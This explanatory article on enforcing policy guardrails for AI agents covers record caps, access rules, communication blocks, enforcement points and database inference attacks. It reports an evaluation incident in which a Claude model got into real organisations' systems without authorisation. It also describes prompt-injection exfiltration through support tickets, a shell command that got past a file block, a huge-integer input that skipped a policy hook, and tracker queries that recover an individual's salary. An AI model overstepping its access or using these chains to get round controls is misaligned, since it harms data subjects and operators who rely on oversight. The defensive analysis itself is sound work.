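# Policy guardrails on AI agents: limits on record retrieval, data access and external communication

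## What a policy guardrail is and how a chain of allowed actions defeats one

A policy guardrail on an AI agent is a rule, set by whoever runs the agent, that allows, changes or blocks what the agent tries to do. Companies write these rules because they now let agents work in customer databases, shared files, mailboxes and the open web, where a mistake can delete or expose data. A rule might cap how many records the agent fetches, keep it out of a table of payments, or stop it from writing to anyone outside the company. Many of these rules apply to one action at a time. Harm often comes from several actions combined, so an agent can follow every rule and still cause the harm the rules were meant to prevent.

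### Agents and tool calls

A large language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program gives it tools, which are software functions that do things like search a customer table, read a file or post a message. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments, such as a customer number or the text of a message. The program runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes either another request or a final answer. Each request is a tool call. An agent handling a complaint about a late parcel might make one call to read the complaint, another to look up the order and a third to post a reply.

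This arrangement makes the agent easier to control, because the model can only send requests through a program and cannot access the database directly. Control is still difficult because nobody fixes the order of the calls beforehand. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, treat the agent as "an untrusted stochastic caller", meaning that nobody can predict at the start of a session which tools it will pick.

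### Why the agent's own judgement is not enough

An agent can go wrong by itself or because an outsider steers it. Its own mistakes include deleting the wrong files or clearing a live database, two examples the programmer Simon Willison gave in August 2026. They can also be much more serious. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and then got into the real systems of three organisations without authorisation.

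Outsiders usually steer an agent through prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that the agent takes as instructions. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the model cannot reliably rank them by origin. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent, by emailing it or filing a support ticket, can therefore try to give it orders. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack that also depends on software mixing trusted and untrusted text.

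The success rate of these attacks varies widely with the model and the test. The security firm PromptArmor plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* reports that they succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the original 21 models, but far less often against the strongest: 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, and succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic also commissioned an outside evaluation of its coding agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", which screens the agent's actions in place of a human reviewer. All 720 attempts failed, though Willison would like to see this result independently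 confirmed.

These figures can all be right, since the attacks and tasks differ and the last result is for a model plus a screening layer. Even a low success rate is a problem for an operator, because an attacker who can file one ticket can usually file a hundred. If those attempts were independent, a 2.4% success rate would give the attacker about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, though real attempts are not independent.

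### Three guardrails and two kinds of limit

Three guardrails address the obvious risks of giving an agent access to company data. A record-retrieval cap limits how many records the agent may fetch, in one call or over a period. A data-access restriction specifies which tables, columns, rows or files it may read. A communication block forbids it from sending anything to destinations that aren't on a permitted list.

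The record-retrieval cap is a numeric limit, which compares a quantity with a threshold. Operators also set numeric limits on calls, bytes and money. A numeric limit has to specify what it counts and over what period, such as 50 records per call or per day. The data-access restriction and the communication block are categorical limits, which allow or forbid a kind of action regardless of the amount. Their categories are hard to define, because a rule that names a table doesn't cover the same facts stored elsewhere.

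Written policies can mix numbers and categories. Schneider and colleagues propose that every tool carry a policy with six parts:

- the security controls that apply to it, taken from a US government catalogue, each set to allow, restrict or deny
- the most sensitive class of data it handles, from Public up to Restricted
- whether that data must stay inside the organisation
- whether the tool sends data out, takes data in, does both or works only internally
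- the network zones it may run in
- the longest session it may take part in, 48 hours by default

Only the session length is a numeric limit, and nothing in the list counts records.

Vendors also commonly use the word "guardrail", confusingly, for products that try to detect hostile text before it does damage. Willison is scathing about these because a product that catches 95% of attacks has failed by the standards of web security. His complaint is about guessing what a text means. A policy guardrail, in the sense used here, checks whether a given action is permitted, without making such a guess.

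### Rules in the instructions and rules in code

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its instructions, such as "fetch no more than 50 records" or "leave the payments table alone." The model reads these instructions in the same sequence as any text an outsider has managed to add, so they only make a bad call less likely. A developer can instead put the limit in code outside the model, which inspects each tool call and refuses any that break the limit. This code refuses a request for 51 records regardless of what text led the model to make it.

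Supabase, a database company, has an MCP server that lets AI agents query a customer's database. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting tools to models.) The company wrapped query results in warnings that told the model to ignore any commands inside them. It tested the warnings on weaker models, which are more vulnerable to prompt injection, and also experimented with classifiers. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". The server also has limits enforced in code: a read-only mode that prevents write queries, a mode that confines queries to one project, and switches that remove whole groups of tools. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research literature and concludes that agents are safer when the structure of the system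 enforces its boundaries than when prompts alone describe them.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, is an enforced communication block. It limits outbound network requests that could carry private data to an attacker, but it does not try to keep injected text from reaching the model. Willison approves because the mechanism is deterministic and does not rely on an AI system that an attacker might persuade.

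Operators can also ask a person to approve each call, but this is unreliable. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers review an agent's requests and swapped in one clearly dangerous command partway through each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. According to Anthropic, auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands, though Willison notes that this still lets 11% through.

### The reference monitor

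Checks enforced from outside a suspect program are much older than language models. In 1972 a panel convened for the US Air Force considered how one computer could serve users with different security clearances when any of them might write a hostile program. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) describes the panel's answer, a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a matrix with a row for each user, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations, such as read or write, in each cell.

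Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access (which security engineers now call complete mediation), and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The Honeywell computers of the day met none of these requirements. Their hardware kept a user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system did work on the user's behalf. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large to verify.

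A language model cannot be its own reference monitor by these standards, because outside text can change what it does and nobody can test it completely. The check has to run in a smaller program that the model's output cannot alter.

Complete mediation is also hard to achieve in practice. By default, Google's coding tool Antigravity blocks access to files on a project's ignore list, and developers tend to keep passwords and keys in those files. In a demonstration by PromptArmor that Willison recounts, the tool's file-reading functions blocked access to one such file, but the agent then printed it with a shell command, to which the rule did not apply. Where the software runs the check, and what happens when the check cannot produce a result, matter as much as what the rule forbids.

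Even if the rules are in sound code that runs on every call, Anderson's monitor still compares each access with one cell of a matrix, and the matrix doesn't record what the same user read earlier.

### A support agent that keeps every rule

In an invented example, a company's support agent works under three enforced guardrails: it may fetch at most 50 customer records per call, it may not read the payments table, and it may not email anyone outside the company. Its job requires it to read and write support tickets. Each customer record includes a free-text field where staff leave notes for one another. An outside customer submits a ticket, and the run goes as follows.

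| Step | What the agent does | What the check compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the new ticket | Ticket tool: permitted | Allow |
| 2 | Fetches customer records 1 to 50, notes included | 50 records against a cap of 50; customer table: permitted | Allow |
| 3 to 41 | Fetches the next 50 records, 39 times over | The same comparison each time | Allow, 39 times |
| 42 | Works out from the notes who has unpaid bills, and drafts a summary | Nothing, since there is no tool call | None |
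| 43 | Posts the summary as a comment on the ticket | Ticket tool: permitted; no email involved | Allow |

The outside customer can now see which of up to 2,000 other customers owe the company money. The code would have blocked the agent if it had tried to retrieve 2,000 records at once, open the payments table or email the summary to the customer.

The cap limits each call to 50 records but doesn't limit the number of calls, so an agent that makes $k$ calls can retrieve up to $50k$ records. A cumulative limit would cap the total, but a limit of 500 records a day would stop this run only after ten fetches, when the agent already had 500 customers' records. It would also stop an agent doing legitimate work on any day when more than 500 customers wrote in.

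The data-access restriction fails because it blocks only the payments table, and the information the company wanted to protect also appears in support notes. Someone in support once wrote that a customer had promised to settle the March invoice by Friday. The agent can infer from that note that the invoice was unpaid, without any payments data. No check catches the inference because it happens inside the model, between calls. The company could hide the notes field, but staff wrote those notes for the kind of work the agent does.

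Whoever wrote the communication block had email in mind and thought of tickets as internal, but data can leave the company through a ticket that an outsider can read. Reclassifying that ticket as an external destination would not solve the problem, because the agent's job is to answer customers in their tickets. Distinguishing a proper reply from a leak at step 43 requires knowing where the words in the comment came from, and that information is in the 41 calls before it. A rule that takes the whole history of a run into account could use that information, but a per-call check cannot, because it judges each call without regard to earlier ones.

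The calls and verdicts in the table would be the same whatever led the agent to act. The ticket may have carried injected instructions, or an employee may have asked for a list of accounts in arrears and the agent put the answer in the wrong place.

Schneider and colleagues give a shorter example. A file reader and a web client each pass their own security checks, but an agent that has both can read an internal document and post it to an outside server. They find that many agent frameworks authorise each call but largely omit checking the combined permissions of the whole chain.

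### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination that opens an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The support agent has all three because it can access customer records, reads the incoming ticket and can write a comment that the customer can read. Willison stresses that any tool that can make a web request can also send data out, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click.

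*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises an attack that General Analysis demonstrated in mid-2025 on a database connected through Supabase's MCP server. Like the invented case, it used a ticket to get data out. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains an attacker's instructions. The assistant follows them, reads a private table of access tokens and writes the contents back into the ticket, where the attacker can see them. Supabase's row-level security, which restricts the rows each user may see, did not prevent this because the assistant was working under a privileged role that is exempt from it. Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way. The attack was easier than the one in the invented case because no rule barred the assistant from reading the table.

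Willison recommends removing one of the three elements, and the agent's channel for sending data out is generally the easiest to remove without making it useless. In the Supabase case, read-only mode removes that channel because the assistant can no longer write to the ticket. The same change would stop the support agent from replying.

The trifecta describes theft by an outsider, but some harmful chains involve neither theft nor an outsider. The employee's list of debtors can be misplaced without any hostile text. Schneider and colleagues describe another chain, in which a database tool handles confidential records and a planning tool has only the controls required for less sensitive internal data. Each tool works correctly alone, but when an agent uses both in one run, confidential records pass through the planning tool without the protections they require, even though no data leaves the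 organisation.

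## One limit of 100 search results, enforced in four places

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) reports a test of one policy in four pieces of software that should all apply it. Its example is a research assistant that searches company filings with a tool called `sec_search`, whose `limit` argument sets the number of results. The operator's policy caps that argument at 100, which should be easy to enforce because the check only compares two numbers. Shaw sent the same test calls through all four pieces of software, and in one of them a large enough number kept the check from running.

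The system under test, Oathpost, checks agents' tool calls and logs the decisions. Shaw built it and also wrote the test suite, the test cases and the faults used to measure how much the tests could catch. Oathpost is a development version whose source code is not yet public, so outsiders cannot rerun the experiments, and the favourable results deserve some caution. The defect is easier to believe, because developers have little reason to invent flaws in their own products.

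### The path of one call

Engineers usually split policy enforcement between two pieces of software. The decision point is a service that evaluates the policy and returns allow or deny. The enforcement point intercepts the action and applies that decision. An operator can then write the policy once and apply it in several places. This division predates AI agents, and in the model that the US standards agency NIST published as SP 800-207, the enforcement point sits between a user and a resource. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places it on the tool call instead, where it can stop an agent from sending a message or moving money even if the agent may lawfully read the data involved.

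In Shaw's example, the agent calls `sec_search` with a request for $10^{30}$ results. A model can generate any number, and unusual values often break software. The enforcement point holds the call and sends the decision point a description of it: the agent's role (here "analyst"), its identity and login method, the tool's name, the arguments, and the destination if there is one. The decision point checks this description against the rules for that role, which fall into six groups.

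| Group | What the rules check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is calling, and how they logged in | The credential is still valid |
| Authorization | Which tools the role may use | `sec_search` and `doc_fetch` only |
| Arguments | The values passed to the tool | `limit` is at most 100 |
| Target | Where the call goes | The host is on an allowlist |
| Quota | How often the agent calls | At most 3 calls per minute |
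| Authority | On whose behalf the agent acts | At most one step of delegation |

The rule on `limit` caps the number of records an agent can request in a single call. It doesn't count the results returned. Under the quota in the table, an agent could still collect up to 300 results a minute by fetching page after page.

A companion paper on the same system, Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, sets out what the decision point does with each request:

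1. It confirms that it and its policy engine have the same version of the policy.
2. It reads counters of recent calls from a fast in-memory store.
3. It works out the call's destination and looks up the tool in a registry.
4. Two separate engines evaluate the policy. If they disagree about which rules fail, the service gives no decision.
5. It checks delegations, human approvals, budgets and kill switches, which let an operator halt an agent or a tool at once.
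6. It writes the decision to the audit log.
7. It sends the answer.

A request for $10^{30}$ results gets the answer DENY, and the enforcement point doesn't run the search. The answer gives a verdict for every rule, including those the request passed, so an operator can see that the argument limit caused the refusal. It also includes the identifier of the audit record, which is created before the answer is sent.

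### Writing the limit in Rego and Cedar

Oathpost's operators write their policy in a plain configuration file, which a compiler turns into data for both engines. One of the engines is Open Policy Agent, an open-source program with its own policy language, Rego. Other developers use Rego for agents too. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* describes a package for moving approval rules out of an agent's code and into Rego files, which people can review and test separately. Styra's *Rego Cheat Sheet*, from the company that created Open Policy Agent, has an example of a numeric quota:

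```
default request_quota := 100
request_quota := 1000 if input.user.internal
```

Internal users get 1,000 requests and others get 100. The word `input` refers to the data that the enforcement point sent.

A rule that caps `limit` at 100 may not stop a call that leaves `limit` out. In Rego, a reference to a value that doesn't exist is "undefined", and a rule that depends on it has no effect. If an operator denies everything by default and allows a search when `limit` is at most 100, the policy refuses a call without `limit` because no rule allows it. If the operator instead allows everything by default and denies a search when `limit` is over 100, the same call goes through, and the tool returns its usual number of results.

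Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses a language called Cedar. Its service for checking agents' tool calls came out of preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a refund tool as its example. Without the conditions on who is asking, and with the gateway's address left out, the rule is:

```
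permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"..."
) when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

Cedar denies any request that no `permit` rule matches, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. AWS's official documentation says refunds in the example must be "$500 or less", but the one-line limit uses `<` instead of `<=`, a harmless error that would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

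Cedar also ignores any rule that produces an error, for instance when a calculation exceeds the largest integer Cedar supports, $2^{63}-1$. An error in a `permit` rule may therefore block a legitimate call, while an error in a `forbid` rule may let through a call that the operator meant to block. In both languages, it is safer to write a limit as a condition for permission than as a reason for refusal.

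The rules above depend only on the current request. AWS has since added a language called Dogwood, which accepts every Cedar rule. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, Dogwood also allows conditions on what happened earlier in the session.

### What each enforcement point can see

Oathpost can intercept a call at four enforcement points. A wrapper around each tool runs inside the agent's own program. A gateway sits in front of an MCP server. A proxy sits on the agent's network connection, which suits agents whose code the operator doesn't control. A hook is a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call. All four send their requests to the same decision point, but they have access to different parts of the call. Of Shaw's test cases, 1,540 could go through the decision point. The table shows how many of those each enforcement point could not pass on unchanged.

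| Enforcement point | What it sees | Cases it could not carry | Of these, due to the test adapters | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the agent's code | All arguments and the tool's definition, but no network destination | 0 (baseline) | n/a | 39.5 ms |
| Tool-server gateway | Tool name and arguments | 1,195 (78%) | 878 | 91.8 ms |
| Network proxy | Destination and the top-level fields of the request body, but no tool definition | 367 (24%) | 0 | 54.7 ms |
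| Coding-agent hook | Tool name and input as reported by the coding agent, with a path or web address for its own file and fetch tools | 1,188 (77%) | 857 | 43.9 ms |

The high percentages for the gateway and the hook are mostly an artefact of the test adapters, the programs that fed cases into each enforcement point. Shaw's gateway adapter had no destination rules, and the hook adapter never used the coding agent's own file and web tools. Without the cases affected by these gaps, the gateway missed 317 and the hook 331, slightly fewer than the proxy. Shaw worked out this split by reading the code and did not test the other configurations. The wrapper's zero is also partly an artefact, because its cases went straight to the decision point and included destinations that are not visible to a real wrapper.

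Some gaps are real limits of the software. For example, a web request has no field for a chain of delegation, so the proxy cannot pass one on. The times come from a single laptop and include writing the audit record, so they are better for ranking the four enforcement points than for predicting the speed of a real deployment.

The cap of 100 transfers well between enforcement points. The gateway and the proxy handled all 266 cases about arguments, and the hook handled 261. Destination rules did much worse in the gateway and the hook, which, as tested, each handled 3 of 859 cases. The proxy handled 831.

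If a call reaches the decision point without a destination, Oathpost marks the destination rules as not applicable and allows the call, even if the policy has an allowlist. An operator who writes an allowlist but enforces it only at a gateway without destination rules therefore has no communication block. The audit record shows that the rule didn't apply, which can alert an operator who reads it.

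### Observe and enforce, open and closed

Each role in Oathpost runs in one of two modes. In observe mode, the decision point records its verdict but the call goes ahead regardless, so operators can try out a policy without disrupting anyone's work. In enforce mode, only allowed calls run. AWS calls the same two modes LOG_ONLY and ENFORCE, and its *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* advises customers to test a policy in LOG_ONLY before switching to ENFORCE.

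A separate setting determines what happens when the decision point gives no usable answer, for example because it has crashed. A fail-closed role refuses the call, while a fail-open role runs it and raises an alert. Oathpost's default is fail-open, even for roles in enforce mode, so an operator who wants a policy to hold during an outage has to change the setting.

### The integers that skipped the check

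Oathpost comes with 186 test cases. Shaw generated 1,360 more by combining the six groups of rules with inputs that software often handles inconsistently, such as huge integers, negative zero, look-alike letters and unusual spellings of network addresses. The generated cases have no expected answers, so they test only whether every enforcement point gets the same result.

Each of the three full runs made 1,865 comparisons between the wrapper and one of the other three enforcement points. The decisions, verdicts on individual rules and audit records matched every time, and the outcomes were identical across runs. Since all four enforcement points use the same decision point, the agreement mainly shows that they describe calls to it correctly.

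Comparing decisions alone would have been a weak test of that, because a gateway that loses the `limit` argument seems to work until someone writes a rule about `limit`. When Shaw deliberately made the enforcement points drop a call's arguments, the outcome changed in only 120 of 217 cases. The suite caught the other 97 by comparing the request that reached the decision point with what the caller had supplied.

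Five generated cases produced no comparison because their calls never reached the decision point through the hook, so the hook got no decision. Each had an integer of magnitude $2^{53}$ (about nine quadrillion) or more in `limit`. The decision point denied these calls and recorded the denial when they came through the wrapper, the gateway or the proxy.

A size check caused the fault. Before contacting the decision point, the hook software checks that the tool's input is under 4 mebibytes. To measure the input, the hook writes it out with a library that accepts integers only up to $2^{53}-1$, because the usual floating-point format can't represent every integer beyond that point exactly. A larger integer causes an error, and the hook treats any error at this step as an oversized input. It then stops without contacting the decision point, a design that assumes the decision point would reject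 an oversized input anyway. The input in this case was tiny, and the decision point can handle such integers.

In a fail-closed session, the hook then refuses the call, but it gives the wrong reason and leaves no decision record. It would also refuse a harmless call that contained a large integer. In a fail-open session, the hook returns no verdict and adds one to a counter of missing records. The coding agent's own permission system then determines whether the call runs. Shaw tested the hook by itself with a stand-in for the decision point, so the experiment did not measure how often a real coding agent would run the call.

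The large integer doesn't have to be in `limit`. An agent could include one in the arguments of any call, even a call that another rule forbids, and Oathpost would not stop the call in a fail-open session. The policy and the decision point were both correct, but the check did not run on every access, which Anderson requires.

Shaw's hand-written cases had no integers that large, and an earlier test of such values covered only the wrapper and the proxy. Checks that run before the decision point, such as size limits and parsers, are a sensible place to look for similar faults in other products, because they are built on separate assumptions about what the decision point will accept.

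### Outages and the audit log

An outage is a more ordinary way to lose a decision than a fault like this. In the companion study, Shaw ran calls through the wrapper for a minute at a time and, midway through, shut down the database, the decision point or the in-memory store for 20 seconds.

An enforcing, fail-closed role never ran a call without a recorded ALLOW. It refused 364 of its 6,163 calls. It completed every call when there was no outage, so those refusals resulted from failing closed during outages. An observing, fail-open role ran all 5,647 of its calls, including 103 that had no decision and were noted only in a local journal.

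Heavy traffic can have the same effect as a crash. Each worker process of the decision point accepts 64 requests at once and rejects the rest without recording anything. The wrapper retries at most twice and then treats the service as unavailable. A burst of calls could therefore switch off the policy for a fail-open role, although Shaw did not test this through the wrapper.

If the in-memory store is lost, then for any role that isn't both enforcing and fail-closed, the decision point keeps running with its counters of recent calls set to zero, so a quota of three calls a minute no longer limits anything. The decision point can still apply the cap of 100 results, which needs no counter. But most of its responses in this state took longer than the two seconds the wrapper waits, and by then a call from a fail-open role has already run.

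The audit log is designed to make tampering visible. Each record includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the record's contents and the previous record's hash. If someone alters an old record, the later hashes no longer match. This check doesn't detect missing records at the end of the log, because the remaining hashes still match.

Oathpost deals with this by saving each record before it answers. Shaw tested this with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, frozen services and a full disk. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision a client received was in the log. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed writes before they were safely on disk. With that change, crashes lost seven decisions over five runs, but every log still passed its integrity check.

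An ALLOW in the log doesn't prove that the tool ran. Over the 70 fault runs, 4,548 decisions (3.6%) took longer than two seconds to arrive, and another 287 requests had a record although no answer reached the client. To know what an agent did, an auditor also needs a record of execution. Microsoft describes a log for its own agent controls that covers the attempted call, the decision and the outcome.

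Saving the record before answering also slows the system down, taking about 45% of the server's time per decision under light load. A single customer organisation could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. Four organisations had about three times the combined throughput of one, because each has its own log.

### Refusing, rewriting and truncating

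A system can refuse an oversized request, rewrite it, or truncate the results. Suppose the agent asks for 500 filings under a cap of 100. If the enforcement point refuses, the search doesn't run, and an agent that learns the reason can ask again for 100. If the system rewrites the request, it changes 500 to 100 before the search runs. If it truncates the results, the search finds all 500 filings, and the system cuts the list to 100 before returning it to the agent.

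Rewriting a request instead of denying it saves the agent from having to send another, and some systems offer this as a standard outcome. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a design for controlling many different agents from one place, can allow, deny, rewrite or escalate an action. Oathpost can also return changes to a call's arguments, for example to remove an access key. But when a system rewrites a search, the agent gets results for a different search from the one it requested. The agent may then report that a company has 100 filings on a subject when there are 500, unless the system tells it about the change.

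Oathpost also checks rewrites less thoroughly than refusals. Only one of its two policy engines produces rewrites, and the check between the engines compares only which rules failed. To test that check, Shaw planted small errors in the engines' code, one at a time. Of the 343 altered versions that loaded, 228 made the engines disagree about at least one test case, and the system would then have refused to decide. Another seven changed only a rewrite, and the system would have answered without detecting the error.

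Truncation happens after the tool has run, so it can't limit actions. An email sent to 500 people can't be cut back to 100. For searches, its value depends on where the rest of the data goes. According to Glean's *Agent execution limits*, the company's workplace agents receive a shortened version when a tool returns too much data, sometimes with a count of all matching records and a link to download the full result. These limits work for controlling cost, delay and output quality, which is their purpose, but they would not keep the other 400 filings from the agent, since the link leads to all of them.

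A limit meant to protect data has to cover everything the tool returns. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes an enforcement point that handles the whole exchange with a tool and translates it into terms a policy can refer to, including individual records and fields.

Glean also caps the number of tool calls in a run. It warns that an agent making one call per database record may reach that cap, and suggests alternatives such as batching by time period or querying a data warehouse in a single step. This is sensible for controlling cost, but it works against a cap on record retrieval, because a tight limit on calls encourages an agent to fetch more records in each one. Tightly limiting the records per call then encourages the agent to make more calls.

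## A database agent that answers only permitted queries

A cap on rows per call makes copying a table slower, but often not by much. Suppose a company has 20,000 customers, and its agent may fetch 50 rows per call and make 3 calls per minute. An employee could have the agent copy the whole customer table in 400 calls, which would take about 2 hours and 13 minutes and break none of the agent's rules.

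Some real limits are much looser. data-everything publishes a server that connects agents to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. By default it returns up to 1,000 rows per query, so the same copy takes 20 queries, and its list of permitted datasets includes every dataset. Google's own BigQuery tools include one that fetches more pages of results from a finished query, and according to Google Cloud's *MCP Reference*, the agent can set the page size. Paging is meant to keep a large result from filling the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once.

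Limits on the rate of calls have the same weakness. *AI/BI Genie Space*, a post by Rumesh on the forum of the data company Databricks, cites a limit of 20 questions per minute for everyone in a workspace who uses the company's Genie agent. If each question led to one query for 50 rows, copying the customer table would take 20 minutes.

### What a cap can count

A cap can apply to rows, records or people, and the three totals soon differ. Suppose a user has an agent fetch 50 orders from 20 customers from a table of orders, then the same 50 again, and then 50 more from 35 other customers. The agent has now fetched 150 rows, which cover 100 different orders and 55 customers.

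| What the cap counts | Count after the three calls | When the count restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Rows per call | 50 each time | At every call |
| Distinct records per session | 100 | When the user opens a new session |
| Distinct people per user | 55 | When the operator resets it |

The company cares about how many customers' data one user has obtained, and the number of distinct people per user is the closest measure of that. It is also the hardest of the three to count, because the software has to identify the user, determine which column identifies a person, and keep a list of everyone each user has looked up.

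Choosing the column also takes thought. Snowflake, a data-warehouse company, offers a related rule that requires a minimum number of rows behind every result. Snowflake's *Tag-based aggregation policies* explains how to make that rule count distinct users instead of rows. In an example in Snowflake's *Implementing entity-level privacy with aggregation policies*, a company with data on viewers counts households, because several viewers can belong to the same household.

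None of these counts works well for totals and averages. A query for the average order in March returns one row with no names in it, but it may read every order in the table.

A query that returns little can also require a great deal of computation. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the security of data agents, which turn a question in ordinary language into database queries and write up the results. In one test, an open-source agent called LAMBDA ran a query that paired every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another table the same size. LAMBDA had no way to cancel a running query, and it stopped responding for 30 minutes. Stopping such a query requires a time limit, such as the optional one in Google's BigQuery tools.

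### Restrictions on tables, columns and rows

A database can restrict a user's access by table, column or row. It can block a whole table, hide a column such as bank details, or mask the column's values. Row-level security adds a condition based on who is asking to every query, so a sales representative for the North who asks for all customers gets only the northern ones.

Hiding a column from the output doesn't protect its values if the agent can still filter on it. For example, an agent that can't display account balances but can query for customers with a balance above 10,000 can work out each balance by repeating the query with different thresholds.

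A bigger practical problem with row-level security is that the database must be able to identify the user behind each request. Wang and colleagues point out that many companies connect their agent through one shared account, which can read far more than most users are allowed to. The database then applies the same rules to every user's requests.

A policy in Snowflake's *Aggregation policies* gives the role ADMIN unrestricted access to a table and lets everyone else see only results that combine at least five rows. If the agent logs in as ADMIN, everyone who can talk to the agent effectively has ADMIN's access. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for a guide to the tax database with sample rows from every table. The agent uses the shared account to open a table of taxpayers' personal details and returns records that the user's own account could not have opened. The Supabase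 attack relied on the same weakness, because the coding assistant worked under a role exempt from row-level security.

If an operator tries to fix this by telling the model who the user is and what that user may see, other text can contradict those instructions. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting false claims about identity or access rights in the data. The attacks succeeded 24% to 56% of the time on four open-source agents, but never on two commercial agents, from Databricks and Google, which the researchers ran under the vendors' default access controls.

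It is safer for the agent to log in to the database with each user's own rights. Row-level security then works as intended, and the system can limit how many people's records each user retrieves.

### Two permitted totals that reveal a forbidden value

Even with the right account, an agent can reveal a protected record without ever fetching it. Companies often let analysts see totals but not individual records. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an analyst asks an agent for the total tax paid in all regions, and then for the total in all regions except North, where there is only one taxpayer. With invented figures, the answers might be:

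| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| Total tax, all regions | $48,210,000 |
| Total tax, all regions except North | $47,893,500 |
| Difference | $316,500 |

The taxpayer in the North therefore paid $316,500. Security researchers call this kind of subtraction differencing. A row cap doesn't prevent it because each answer is a single row, and a data-access restriction doesn't prevent it because the analyst is allowed to see totals. A per-call check misses it, as it did with the support agent, because the second query is harmless without the first and the subtraction needs no tool call.

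Database researchers knew about this problem long before there were agents. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) examined the access controls of their day, including some that tracked where information had come from. They found that even these had "no notion of a history of information already given out", and concluded that access controls were unsuited to solving the problem.

### Minimum group sizes and trackers

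The obvious remedy is to refuse any total that covers too few people. Snowflake sells this as an aggregation policy. Its documentation gives the example of a table of six mountains in three US states, with the minimum group size set to three. A query for the average height in each state returns 4,435 feet for New Hampshire, which has three of the mountains. Vermont has two and Massachusetts one, so the system combines them into one unnamed group and returns their average, 3,543 feet.

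A minimum group size would block a direct request for the North's total, but both queries in the tax example cover enough people to meet it. The database therefore also needs a maximum. If it has $n$ records and a minimum group size of $k$, it should refuse any query that covers more than $n-k$ records, because the records left out would form a group smaller than $k$. This rule blocks the query for all regions except North.

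Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that a database with both limits is still almost always insecure. Their example is a college with 12 employees, where the database answers only queries that cover between 2 and 10 people. Someone wants to know Dodd's salary and knows that she is the only female computer science professor. A direct query covers one person, so the database refuses it.

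The questioner can get around this by splitting the description of Dodd into two parts. Let $A$ be "female" and $B$ be "computer science professor". Then

$$\text{count}(A \text{ and } B) = \text{count}(A) - \text{count}(A \text{ and not } B).$$

The college has five women, four of whom are not computer science professors. Both groups are large enough for the database to answer, and subtracting one count from the other confirms that exactly one person fits Dodd's description. The five women earn $90,000 in total and the four without Dodd earn $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000. The condition "$A$ and not $B$" is called a tracker because it helps the questioner track down facts about one person.

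This tracker works only for Dodd. The paper's main contribution is a general tracker, which works for every group the database refuses to answer about. It can be any characteristic $T$ that at least $2k$ and at most $n-2k$ people share. To get the total for a small forbidden group $C$, the questioner asks for the total over everyone in $C$ or $T$, and then for the total over everyone in $C$ or not in $T$. Together, these two queries cover everyone once and the members of $C$ a second time. Subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for $C$:

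$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or not } T) - q(T) - q(\text{not } T).$$

At the college, "male" is a general tracker because seven employees are men and the permitted range is four to eight. If $C$ is female computer science professors, the four totals are $119,000, $90,000, $104,000 and $90,000. Adding the first two and subtracting the last two again gives Dodd's salary of $15,000. Finding any forbidden total takes at most six queries, so an agent limited to three calls a minute could do it in about two minutes.

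General trackers are also easy to find. In a database of 5,000 taxpayers with a minimum group size of 50, any characteristic that 100 to 4,900 of them share is a general tracker. Denning and colleagues prove that a general tracker always exists if $n$ is at least $4k$ and the records fall into at least $2k+1$ distinguishable classes. They also cite a result that often more than 99% of the possible groups in a database are trackers if the values in each category are equally common, in which case a questioner could find one by guessing.

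Raising the minimum size $k$ doesn't solve the problem. General trackers can exist until $k$ reaches a quarter of the database, and a variant that uses two characteristics can work up to a third. By then the database refuses most of the questions analysts want to ask. Denning and colleagues conclude that a database can't give exact totals for whatever group a user chooses and also keep individual records completely secret.

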